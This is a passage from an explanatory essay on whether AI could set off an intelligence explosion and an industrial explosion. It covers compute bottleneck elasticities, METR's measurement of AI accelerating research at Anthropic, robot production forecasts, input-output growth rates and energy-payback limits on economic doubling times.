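Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies buy. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. Companies should therefore have used far more computing per employee if it easily replaces researchers, but hardly changed the ratio if research needs the two in fixed proportion.

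They collected data on salaries, staff numbers, training runs and the price of renting chips for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This gave 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They then fitted two models and got opposite results.

The first model counts all research computing alike and gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when salaries rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6% more computing per employee. If this estimate is right, a shortage of chips would do little to stop a software intelligence explosion.

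The second model counts only experiments near the size of the leading models. Each operation became cheaper over the decade, but the leading models grew so much that each of these experiments became more expensive, even relative to salaries. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments. With a fixed number of chips, progress could then accelerate only if software improvements became easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because it would mean that even a constant number of human researchers would make accelerating progress.

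The data can't show which model is right. The first relies on better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. The figures for research computing are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's computing implies a ratio of nine to one, which is 27 times higher. If the ratio were off by the same factor throughout, the elasticity would not change. But if the ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, especially the second, because a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments never changed.

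A controlled experiment would be more informative. A company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing and compare their progress, as Ho and Whitfill propose. This would be expensive, but AI companies could learn how much their automated researchers are worth.

### Two calculations from 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes working around the missing elasticity by estimating how much more research a slightly better AI makes possible. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score combining many test results. By its estimates, raising the score by one point takes about 15% better training software, and software has improved about as fast as research effort has grown. Each point therefore takes about 15% more research effort. The self-improvement loop sustains itself only if each point makes AI useful enough to supply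 that extra effort.

The paper estimates that each point has actually raised productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, and the best Claude model at the time of the calculation scored 16 points higher than the one released with the company's first coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

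The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. But the gain probably wasn't spread evenly. If AI became four times as useful over the last eight points alone, each point would have added about 19%, enough to sustain the loop. The paper predicts that the figure will rise.

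Even a loop that passes the threshold may speed up growth only temporarily. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the computing, and AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls by slightly less than half, and nearly all further savings have to come from the other stage. Some methods also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already runs a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can at most become twice as fast by using the chip more fully.

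Another problem is that AI ability may not simply equal software multiplied by computing. The paper cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many improvements apparently help only with more computing. In an extreme version of this relationship, ability equals the amount of computing multiplied by either the software level or the amount of computing, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of computing, raising the software level from 10 to 1,000 would then not increase ability without more chips.

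Tadepalli distinguishes AI's capability, the share of AI research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing on tasks it already handles. He shows that an explosion needs both to improve fast enough. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less computing.

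For efficiency, he divides the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research staff. The computing needed for a fixed task has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, just above the required 1. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time, with length measured by the time skilled people need. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the growth that came from extra computing, he gets a return of 3.45.

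Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. He warns against reading this as a probability. Better data on efficiency would help most, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. The model also leaves out the computing that experiments need, so it can't be used to answer the main objection. Including that computing would probably lower the 49% figure.

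### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from one company. Evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

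Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times what it was before.

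METR's assessment partly separates the effect of better software from that of more computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. But Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing, so the result doesn't show how fast progress would be if that growth stopped. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

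We can't infer the elasticity from a speed-up of this size either. If AI had multiplied research labour by four on fixed chips, the formula with equal weights would give 1.6 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5, and twice the output at 1. Both results fit METR's estimate. The difference between them would become obvious only with hundreds of times as much labour.

Test scores can also rise because a model uses more computation for each answer. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, around the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. The fourth showed no acceleration. It allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which may have limited their gains from the new methods.

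Other studies measure how well AI does research work, not how fast software improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. In an Anthropic comparison from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Neither result shows how much of the improvement came from extra computing power.

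AI labour also needs chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If the number of chips were fixed, every chip used to run an agent would be unavailable for experiments.

Anthropic reports that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues this plausibly means coding agents have more than doubled researchers' productivity. If code and other work had to stay in fixed proportion, someone who used to spend half the day coding could at most double their output of code. An eightfold increase suggests that researchers have found ways to replace other work with code, for example by trying more ideas instead of choosing carefully among them. The argument assumes the extra code is worth having, and others at METR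 disagree with its assumptions.

Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve is a clearer example of a pure software gain. Whitfill and Wu note that it found better algorithms that cut a language model's training time by 1%. Software progress as a whole, at its usual rate of threefold a year, saves that much in about three days. But the example dates from 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured.

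AI is therefore very probably speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic. But all the measurements of overall progress come from companies whose computing capacity was growing fast, so they don't show that this feedback loop could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips.

### How far could software and chips improve?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that better software could raise effective compute about 10¹³-fold. They start from the human brain, which they think performs around 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. A future model in their projection needs 10²⁹ operations to train, so matching the brain's efficiency would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10⁵. They multiply this by a further 10⁴ to 10¹² because an AI could learn from better data and use better methods than the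 brain does. The total gain is between 10⁹ and 10¹⁷, with 10¹³ as the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

This estimate is very speculative because no known law of physics sets the smallest number of operations that learning requires. But if the estimate is even roughly right, Davidson's 100,000-fold explosion would end well short of the limit. Diminishing returns or a shortage of chips for experiments would be more likely to stop it than that limit.

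Physics sets a minimum on the energy that ordinary computing needs. Under Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits. Davidson and colleagues assume 10 to account for intermediate steps, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

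Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, and Landauer's limit is about 3 million times higher. The current kind of chip seems able to improve only about 200-fold. Leading AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take 16 years, and reaching Landauer's limit would take 44. AI could speed up the design work, but factories would still have to make the new chips. Reversible computing could in principle exceed the limit, because it avoids erasing information.

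## How fast could factories and robots multiply if machines did all the work?

AI that can do research still depends on people to build its chip plants and power stations. If robots could do that work too, the supply of chips, electricity and everything else could grow without waiting for human workers. In an *industrial explosion*, automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, and physical production accelerates. This resembles NASA's lunar factory, except that the seed is all of present-day industry. Human industry already makes all its own machines, so closure would be complete once robots could replace the workers.

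### How many robots can industry build now?

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, so the trend is a poor guide to demand for robots that do useful work. Production of four-legged robots, about 81,000 in 2025, was doubling every ten months. Industrial arms are a more mature product, and their output of about 570,000 a year takes around eight years to double.

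Reducers, the precision gears that trade a motor's speed for turning force, would run short first. A humanoid needs 20 to 40. Factories make about 3 million a year of one type, the planetary reducer, and a fairly simple humanoid uses six of these. Existing supply could support at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. Robots with very dexterous hands could need at least three times as many reducers. But making these gears doesn't require clean rooms like those in chip plants, and Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily in production.

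A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Roughly 40,000 people could build these plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

To see how much faster output can grow when money is no object, Denain and Rivière looked at wars:

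| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
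| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

The estimate for robots uses a ratio of 1.4 to 2.2, a range that excludes the ratios for rubber and drones. Wartime production is an imperfect guide because governments could order car makers to build tanks. But robots that could do most manual work might attract far more money than any of these products did.

If demand for humanoid robots jumped at the end of 2027, production growing at wartime rates would reach 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030. Estimates based on counting gears and factories are lower, because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5–3 million a year clearly achievable and 5–10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

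These forecasts assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots. That omission would become serious if factories made 10 million humanoids a year. If each one worked around the clock and replaced four people, a single year's output could do the work of 40 million people.

### An economy with two industries

Economists can calculate how fast machines could multiply if they made one another. The calculation starts from official input-output tables, which show what industries buy from one another. Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s and used them to forecast demand for steel. John von Neumann, who also worked out the logic of self-copying machines, showed how to find the fastest steady growth an economy could reach if it reinvested all its output. This is its *maximum growth rate*, or von Neumann growth rate.

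Suppose an economy has only steel mills and machine shops. Both use the same kind of machine, which contains 50 tonnes of steel. Each machine can make 100 tonnes of steel a year in a mill or one new machine a year in a shop, so one machine in a mill can supply two in shops. If the economy has 300 machines, it grows fastest with 100 in mills and 200 in shops, which add 200 machines a year. The growth rate is 200/300, or 0.67 a year, and the doubling time is 12.5 months. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the rate falls to 0.57 and doubling takes nearly 15 months.

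The same calculation works for hundreds of industries. If x is a list of what every industry produces in a year, then

x = Ax + Dx + rKx

For each industry, A lists the materials used up per unit of output, D lists the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K lists the equipment needed to produce one unit a year. All output goes into materials, replacements or growth, and none goes to consumers. The maximum growth rate is the value of r at which some mix of industries produces exactly enough for these three uses.

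### The calculation for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series of essays, applies this method to the US tables for 2017. Binder adds two industries, robots and computing, which replace all the workers. A humanoid costs $30,000 and replaces about four people because it hardly ever stops. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 people. The figure of 130 assumes that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, but plausible estimates span four orders of magnitude.

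If all plants run around the clock with realistic pauses for maintenance, the maximum growth rate is 0.788 a year, and the economy doubles in under 11 months. This central rate leaves out depletion, construction delays and consumption. In the table, each row adds one burden to those above it:

| What the calculation includes | Plants keep today's hours | Around the clock, with pauses | Every hour of the year |
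|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Mines and wells need twice the equipment | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Delays averaging 1 month for equipment, 6 for buildings | 0.45 (18 months) | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Consumers take part of the output | 0.23 (36 months) | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

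Robots and computing cost little at these prices. Binder's own tables don't support the claim in his August essay that even a tenfold increase in these costs would not affect growth significantly. If robots cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needed ten times the computing, the central rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 and doubling would take 18 months.

The US is not unusual. Binder also calculated doubling times for 17 other rich countries. With free labour and today's working hours, most of their economies would double in between one year and 1.8 years, with Germany's the slowest. The comparison doesn't include China.

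Delays cost more the faster an economy grows, because an unfinished factory makes nothing while everything around it multiplies. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains this with a one-industry economy. If equipment produces a times its own value each year, and new equipment takes τ years to start work, the growth rate g obeys

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With a = 1 and no delay, g is 1 and the economy doubles in about eight months. A one-year delay cuts g to 0.57 and lengthens the doubling time to 15 months. Doubling the equipment's productivity then raises g only to 0.85. Builders add materials gradually, so the average delay for a building is about half its construction time, or about six months for a building that takes a year. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

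The effect of consumption on growth depends on people's preferences. In a standard economic model, the best growth rate is (r − ρ)/θ, where r is the maximum growth rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer the present to the future, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Setting ρ to 0.1 and θ to 1.5 reproduces the last row of the table. Binder also gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, which fits the growth rate before accounting for depletion and delays. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, so even reinvesting half would be a large change.

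### Ore, oil and electricity

Metals barely slow the growth. Iron ore is plentiful, and copper is the bulk metal most likely to become a problem. Miners worked ore containing about 2% copper in 1900 and about 0.5% today. An economy ten times larger would push them to ore with about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. However, mining copper and similar metals is such a small part of the economy that needing 20 times as much equipment for it would lower the central rate only from 0.79 to 0.75. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring.

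The total amount of oil left is a more serious limit. People have already used about half of the recoverable oil, and about 1,500 billion barrels remain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take 700–1,000 billion barrels. Expanding them to five times today's amount would take at least 2,500 billion.

An economy that electrifies instead needs more equipment for each unit of energy. If every plant runs around the clock, the maximum growth rate is 0.45 a year with solar panels and four hours of batteries at the costs expected for 2030, or 0.50 with nuclear power. The economy would then double in 18 or 17 months, respectively, before any delays or consumption. Four hours of storage won't last through the night, so a solar economy would grow more slowly than this unless energy technology improved.

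The third row of the table is therefore too optimistic. Binder meant the rate of 0.70 to allow for replacing fossil fuels, but a full switch lowers it to 0.45–0.50. If delays slowed growth by the same proportion as before, doubling would take 20 to 22 months, or between three and four years if consumers took their share. Either would still be far faster than today, when physical output takes decades to double.

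### Methods that suit robots

All these rates assume that robots use the methods of 2017, which suit expensive human workers. Robots need no offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. If plants run around the clock and construction is as fast as anyone has demonstrated, removing these raises the maximum growth rate to 0.88 a year. Better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and more robots in place of other machinery raise it to 1.28.

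Older production methods could also speed up growth. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less machinery per tonne, which is an advantage when labour costs almost nothing. If each industry with comparable data uses the cheapest method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017, and adopts most of the savings above, the growth rate reaches 1.7–1.8 a year. Binder's overall estimate in the third part of the series is 1 to 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months.

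This range assumes full reinvestment, and Binder did not recalculate the effect of depletion. He is most confident about the gains from removing offices and similar overheads. The gains from cheap equipment depend on how flimsy each machine can be, and nobody has worked that out part by part.

### Getting there from today's economy

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only with the right mix of industries. Suppose that 260 of the 300 machines in the earlier example start in mills, and nobody can move them. Those 260 make enough steel for 520 new machines a year, but the 40 machines in shops can build only 40 a year. If all the new machines go into shops until the mix is right, the economy takes 2.1 years to double and then 1.1 years to double again.

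The US mix of industries is also far from the one that grows fastest. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output, compared with 17% in the fastest-growing mix, and construction would have to rise from under 5% to nearly 20%. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this shift with 71 industries and keeps consumption at or above today's level. It measures the size of the economy by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because utilities expand the slowest of the industries that growth depends on.

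| Assumptions, with plants running around the clock | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| No delays, nearly everything above today's consumption reinvested | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Half-year delay, half of output reinvested | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| One-year delay, 30% of output reinvested | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 years |

Tearing down houses and shops for their materials would save a few months at most. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, which is broadly consistent with Denain and Rivière's forecast of what factories could make after a jump in demand.

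The delays in Binder's series include the time it takes to build something but not the time a buyer waits in the order queue. He attributes the multi-year waits for transformers and gas turbines to order backlogs. Leaving out this waiting time makes sense for an economy that has already expanded its transformer factories. But buyers would still face queues at the start of the transition, and Binder accepts that early delays may be longer than he assumes. These figures also count time only from when machines can do all the work, so they don't predict when the first doubling will happen.

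### Two other routes to about a year

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, for example by watching what they do through phones and advising them. Autonomous robot factories then replace the workers, and eventually very small machines do the building.

For the first stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that office workers who lose their jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives a factor of 12, which they round to 10. In their summary of *The Industrial Explosion*, they expect this increase within a few years. But making ten times as many products would also take roughly ten times as much steel and electricity, which good advice to workers can't fully supply. The estimate is better as a measure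 of how much labour could produce if materials and machines were plentiful.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways that robot factories could double in about a year. First, they compare the roughly $2.6 trillion of value that US manufacturing added in 2022 with its $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the essay misprints trillions as billions). At that rate, factories take about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar think running factories around the clock would make up for slow construction and the cost of labour, and that better management by AI could cut the time to a year or less.

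The second estimate starts from a humanoid that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But robots that multiplied this quickly would also have to build new factories within weeks, which would be very expensive. That raises the estimate to one or two years, and savings on human office work lower it to about one year.

This agreement with Binder is weaker support than it seems. The first method uses the same government statistics as Binder's, and the essay credits him and a colleague with suggesting it. The second depends on the price of robots and the wages of the people they replace, and both would change completely in a robot economy. According to an appendix, early doubling times are likely to be "on the order of a few years", which fits Binder's transition better than his steady rate.

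Forethought expects growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, costs halve with every one to five doublings of production. If robots cost half as much to make, their number could grow twice as fast.

### Can dollars stand in for tonnes?

Input-output tables record inputs in dollars, but building robots takes physical parts. Binder argues that the tables are detailed enough for dollar amounts to closely track the underlying tonnes and kilowatt-hours. That is plausible for steel or electricity, where a dollar buys much the same thing from one year to the next.

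The calculation is less convincing for specialised equipment. The tables list 398 industries, but the data on how much equipment each one needs cover only about 70 groups, so a chip plant is assigned the average for its whole group. The calculation also treats the US as a closed economy, which in effect assumes that US industry could replace Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips at the average cost of similar American products. A missing component, like the wiring missing from NASA's lunar factory, could easily go unnoticed in an industry's total sales.

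Prices can also make copying look harder than it is. *The semiconductor industry and economic growth theory* points out that the value of a chip plant's machines reflects past research as much as anything physical. Nobody has to repeat that research to build a second machine. But a machine's price doesn't show how many people know how to build it, or how long it would take to train robots to build it.

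Binder tested whether the level of detail mattered by using tables with only 45 industries. The US rate with free labour and today's hours fell from 0.61 to 0.54, so more detailed tables might well raise the estimate. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on how statisticians group industries, but none of the tables would reveal a shortage of a particular part.

### Can chip production double every year?

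Such a shortage is most likely in chips. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at Samsung, considers AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. The engineer guesses that such AI, even with capable humanoid robots, would raise the growth rate of capacity for making the most advanced chips by only 20–30% over the next two or three years, from 14% a year to 17 or 18%. At that rate, capacity would take more than four years to double.

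Chip plants are already so automated that humanoid robots would have few people to replace. Building and setting up a lithography machine takes seven to nine months. A wafer can spend months in production, and a new plant making the most advanced chips usually needs one to two years of trial runs before enough of the chips work. AI could analyse each run's results much faster but couldn't make the run itself much shorter.

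Long delays don't by themselves rule out annual doubling. If a plant takes two years to build and start up, an industry that doubles every year must have three plants under construction for each one in operation. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes extra start-up time for chip plants, and the growth rate with 2017 methods is still 0.68 a year. The Samsung engineer assumes that the suppliers of lenses and lithography machines can't expand quickly, while Binder assumes that robots can expand them like any other industry, which nobody has shown. The world's fleet of the most advanced lithography machines is growing by only about 15–30% a year.

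How much this matters depends on how much computing a robot worker needs. With Binder's central figure, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could do the work of about 170 million people at full rated speed, which is roughly the US workforce. Chips would then be unlikely to limit the first few doublings, especially as the stock is growing fast. If matching a human brain takes 100 times as much computing, which is within the estimate's range, the same chips could replace fewer than 2 million people. An industrial explosion would first require better software or many more chip plants. Motors and simple controllers are less of a problem because they can use older kinds of chips.

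### What if people still have to do some of the work?

If machines do 19 of every 20 tasks, workers can move to the remaining one, and output can grow 20-fold before more workers are needed. Binder uses this example to argue that a few tasks machines can't yet do would not matter much. A 20-fold increase is a little over four doublings, and he expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. If people still had to do a third of the work, output could only triple before more workers were needed.

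The argument works best if almost anybody can learn the remaining tasks. If the last one is aligning the mirrors in a lithography machine, the few people who can do it will limit growth much sooner, because training other workers to do it would take years. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute gives a historical example of such a bottleneck. Through the 1950s, fragile vacuum tubes and slow mechanical switches held back radios, amplifiers and early computers, until a single invention, the transistor, replaced them.

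Some economists also expect services to slow growth. As machines make goods cheaper, work that people still do, such as babysitting, takes up a larger share of spending, and the total value of output grows more slowly. Binder accepts this but says it doesn't stop factories from making more factories. He measures physical output and makes no forecast of GDP, so both sides could be right.

### Would societies allow it, and do economists expect it?

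Binder thinks regulation could delay an industrial explosion but that stopping one would be hard, because any country that allowed it would soon overtake the others. Suppose two equal countries can each grow at up to 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years. Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is, according to a comment posted with Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder.

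That is a fair criticism of the growth rates, which describe what an economy could do if its owners put growth ahead of almost everything else. Competition gives owners a reason to do so, but voters may object to mines and power plants near their homes, and governments may fear what a rival's robots, or their own, could do. Binder's argument is strongest for countries that already see each other as military threats.

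Most economists expect much slower growth than Binder does. He cites Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add only about 1% to US GDP over a decade, and objects that it assumes AI's abilities will stay at roughly their 2023 level. In its magazine, the IMF (2025) suggested that AI may rival steam, electricity and computing, but that such technologies have historically taken time to have their full economic effect. Binder replies that a few years of slow adoption matter little when nobody knows whether AI will be able to do all human work by 2030 or only by 2050. People have also adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet, although signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory.

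*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, emphasises that new ideas are getting harder to find. It argues that this seriously weakens forecasts in which growth pays for research and research speeds up growth. The objection applies to some economic models of AI and to Forethought's expectation that robots will keep getting cheaper. It doesn't affect Binder's main calculation, which assumes no new inventions once machines can do all the work.

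The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether machines will be able to do everything. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that standard growth models predict acceleration if machines can do everything, because an economy could then produce its own workers. It adds that other bottlenecks may also have kept past growth slow. Binder himself says that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

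## What is the shortest doubling time that physics allows?

Binder's doubling times for a fully automated economy, from four months to a few years, all assume production methods that somebody has already used, so better technology could shorten them. In a later calculation, also from 2026, he looked for a limit that would still hold after decades of engineering progress. He based it on energy, because everything an economy makes requires energy.

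### Why energy limits the whole economy

An energy system's growth rate cannot exceed one divided by its energy payback time, and in the long run this limits the growth of the whole economy too. Other industries can grow faster than their energy supply for a while by using energy more efficiently, but producing a tonne of steel or aluminium always takes some minimum amount of energy.

The same reasoning applies to every industry that needs its own product, as steelworks need steel. Binder used the US input-output tables to calculate how long each industry must run to replace what went into its own equipment. He again assumed that robots do all the work, run almost nonstop and need no offices.

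| Industry | Payback time, today's energy sources | Payback time, all-electric with solar |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year (doubling in 7 months) | 0.48 a year (doubling in 17 months) |

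In the solar economy, a payback time of 1.6 years limits growth to 0.64 a year. This limit is fairly tight, since the full calculation gives 0.48. With today's energy sources, the limit is very loose. Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, 41 days, which would allow growth of 9 a year, but the economy reaches only 1.15. The payback time for electricity includes the electricity used to make a power plant's steel, but not the electricity used to build the steelworks. Payback time is therefore a good guide to growth only when energy is much slower to expand than everything else.

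### A solar system that lasts one year

Ordinary solar panels have heavy glass and frames to survive outdoors for 25 years. An economy that doubles every few weeks doesn't need such durable panels, because nearly all of its panels are new. Binder therefore designed every part of his system to last one year.

The panel is a plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very strongly. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick and absorbs a different part of the spectrum, an arrangement called a tandem cell.

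Making a square metre of this film takes about 4.1 megajoules (MJ). In a sunny place, the film delivers 40 watts averaged over day and night, so it generates that much energy in 28 hours. Replacing the energy used to make the perovskite alone would take two hours. Most of the manufacturing energy goes into the plastic and the moisture barrier.

A useful system also has to store power for the night and carry it to the factories. Binder's main case has 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines:

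| Part of the system | Payback time, today's processes | Payback time, thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Storage | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| Total | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

Transmission distance affects the total more than any property of the panel does. With no long-distance transmission, the total falls to 4.3 days, and with 3,000 kilometres it rises to 28 days. Storage saves energy over long distances because a line that carries all its power around midday needs about 2.5 times as much metal as one with a steady load.

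Because the system has such a short lifetime, an economy that had stopped growing would still have to replace all of it every year. With an energy payback time of ten days, that would take only about 3% of the energy the system produced.

Several of the technologies are unproven at this scale. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They depend on a catalyst that researchers have tested for hundreds of hours, well short of the 8,760 in a year. Perovskite panels are at an early commercial stage. *Circularity in Perovskite-Based Tandem Photovoltaics for Terawatt-Scale Deployment* (Sekkat, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that prototypes have passed standard heat and humidity tests, but that the panels' lifespan is still uncertain.

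The same review includes independent estimates of the payback time. The median for panels with two perovskite layers is 0.33 years, or about 120 days, compared with 1.5 years for ordinary silicon. That is about 100 times as long as the 28 hours for Binder's film, although both calculations assume similar sunlight. The published estimates mostly describe laboratory devices meant to last for years, so they don't refute the 28-hour figure for a film built to last one year. But if nobody could make panels with a payback time much shorter than 120 days, the economy could not double in less than about 12 weeks, even if cables, batteries and factories took no energy to make.

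### What delays and factories add

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a growth rate of 35 per year, or a doubling time of about a week. Binder makes two main corrections to this estimate.

The first adjustment is for delays. Refining copper takes about a week, and a panel installed at sunset produces nothing until morning. On average, the system uses energy 2.4 days before it can start replacing that energy. As with construction delays, energy used τ days early counts e^(gτ) times as much in an economy that grows at rate g.

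The second is for the factories that make the panels, cables and batteries. The energy used to build a factory hardly matters if the factory runs for 30 years, because a huge amount of product shares the cost. In an economy that grows at rate g, however, the average machine is only 1/g old. At 16 a year, that is about three weeks. Each product then has to carry a much larger share of the energy that went into the machines. Ignoring delays, the growth rate satisfies

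g × (T + Cg) = 1

where T is the payback time without factories and C measures how much energy the factories took to build. With T = 10.4 days and C = 154 days squared, g is 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year.

| What the calculation includes | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Energy payback only | 35 | 7 days |
| Payback and supply delays | 29 | 9 days |
| Payback and factories, no delays | 20 | 13 days |
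| Payback, factories and delays | 16 | 16 days |
| Payback and factories like today's, no delays | 7.8 | 32 days |

Factories matter more to the doubling time as the rest of the system gets lighter. Without storage or long-distance transmission, the payback time is 1.7 days, a sixth of that in the main case, but the doubling time falls only from 16 days to 9. Binder also tried adding up to twelve days of transport and waiting to every link in the supply chain. The doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month across designs with and without storage and long transmission lines.

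He used Anthropic's Claude to help design the system and to estimate the weight and construction time of 36 kinds of plant. A real factory could easily be heavier, but the last row of the table replaces those estimates with the equipment that US industry actually uses, and the doubling time is still about a month. The construction times are a weaker point, since Claude estimated that most plants would take two or three weeks to build.

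One plant that is slow to build can greatly lengthen the doubling time. The converters need silicon switches, and the plant that makes them accounts for only about a tenth of the factories' energy requirement. If that plant took a year to build, Binder's formulas would give a doubling time of more than five weeks instead of 16 days.

### The least energy that materials need

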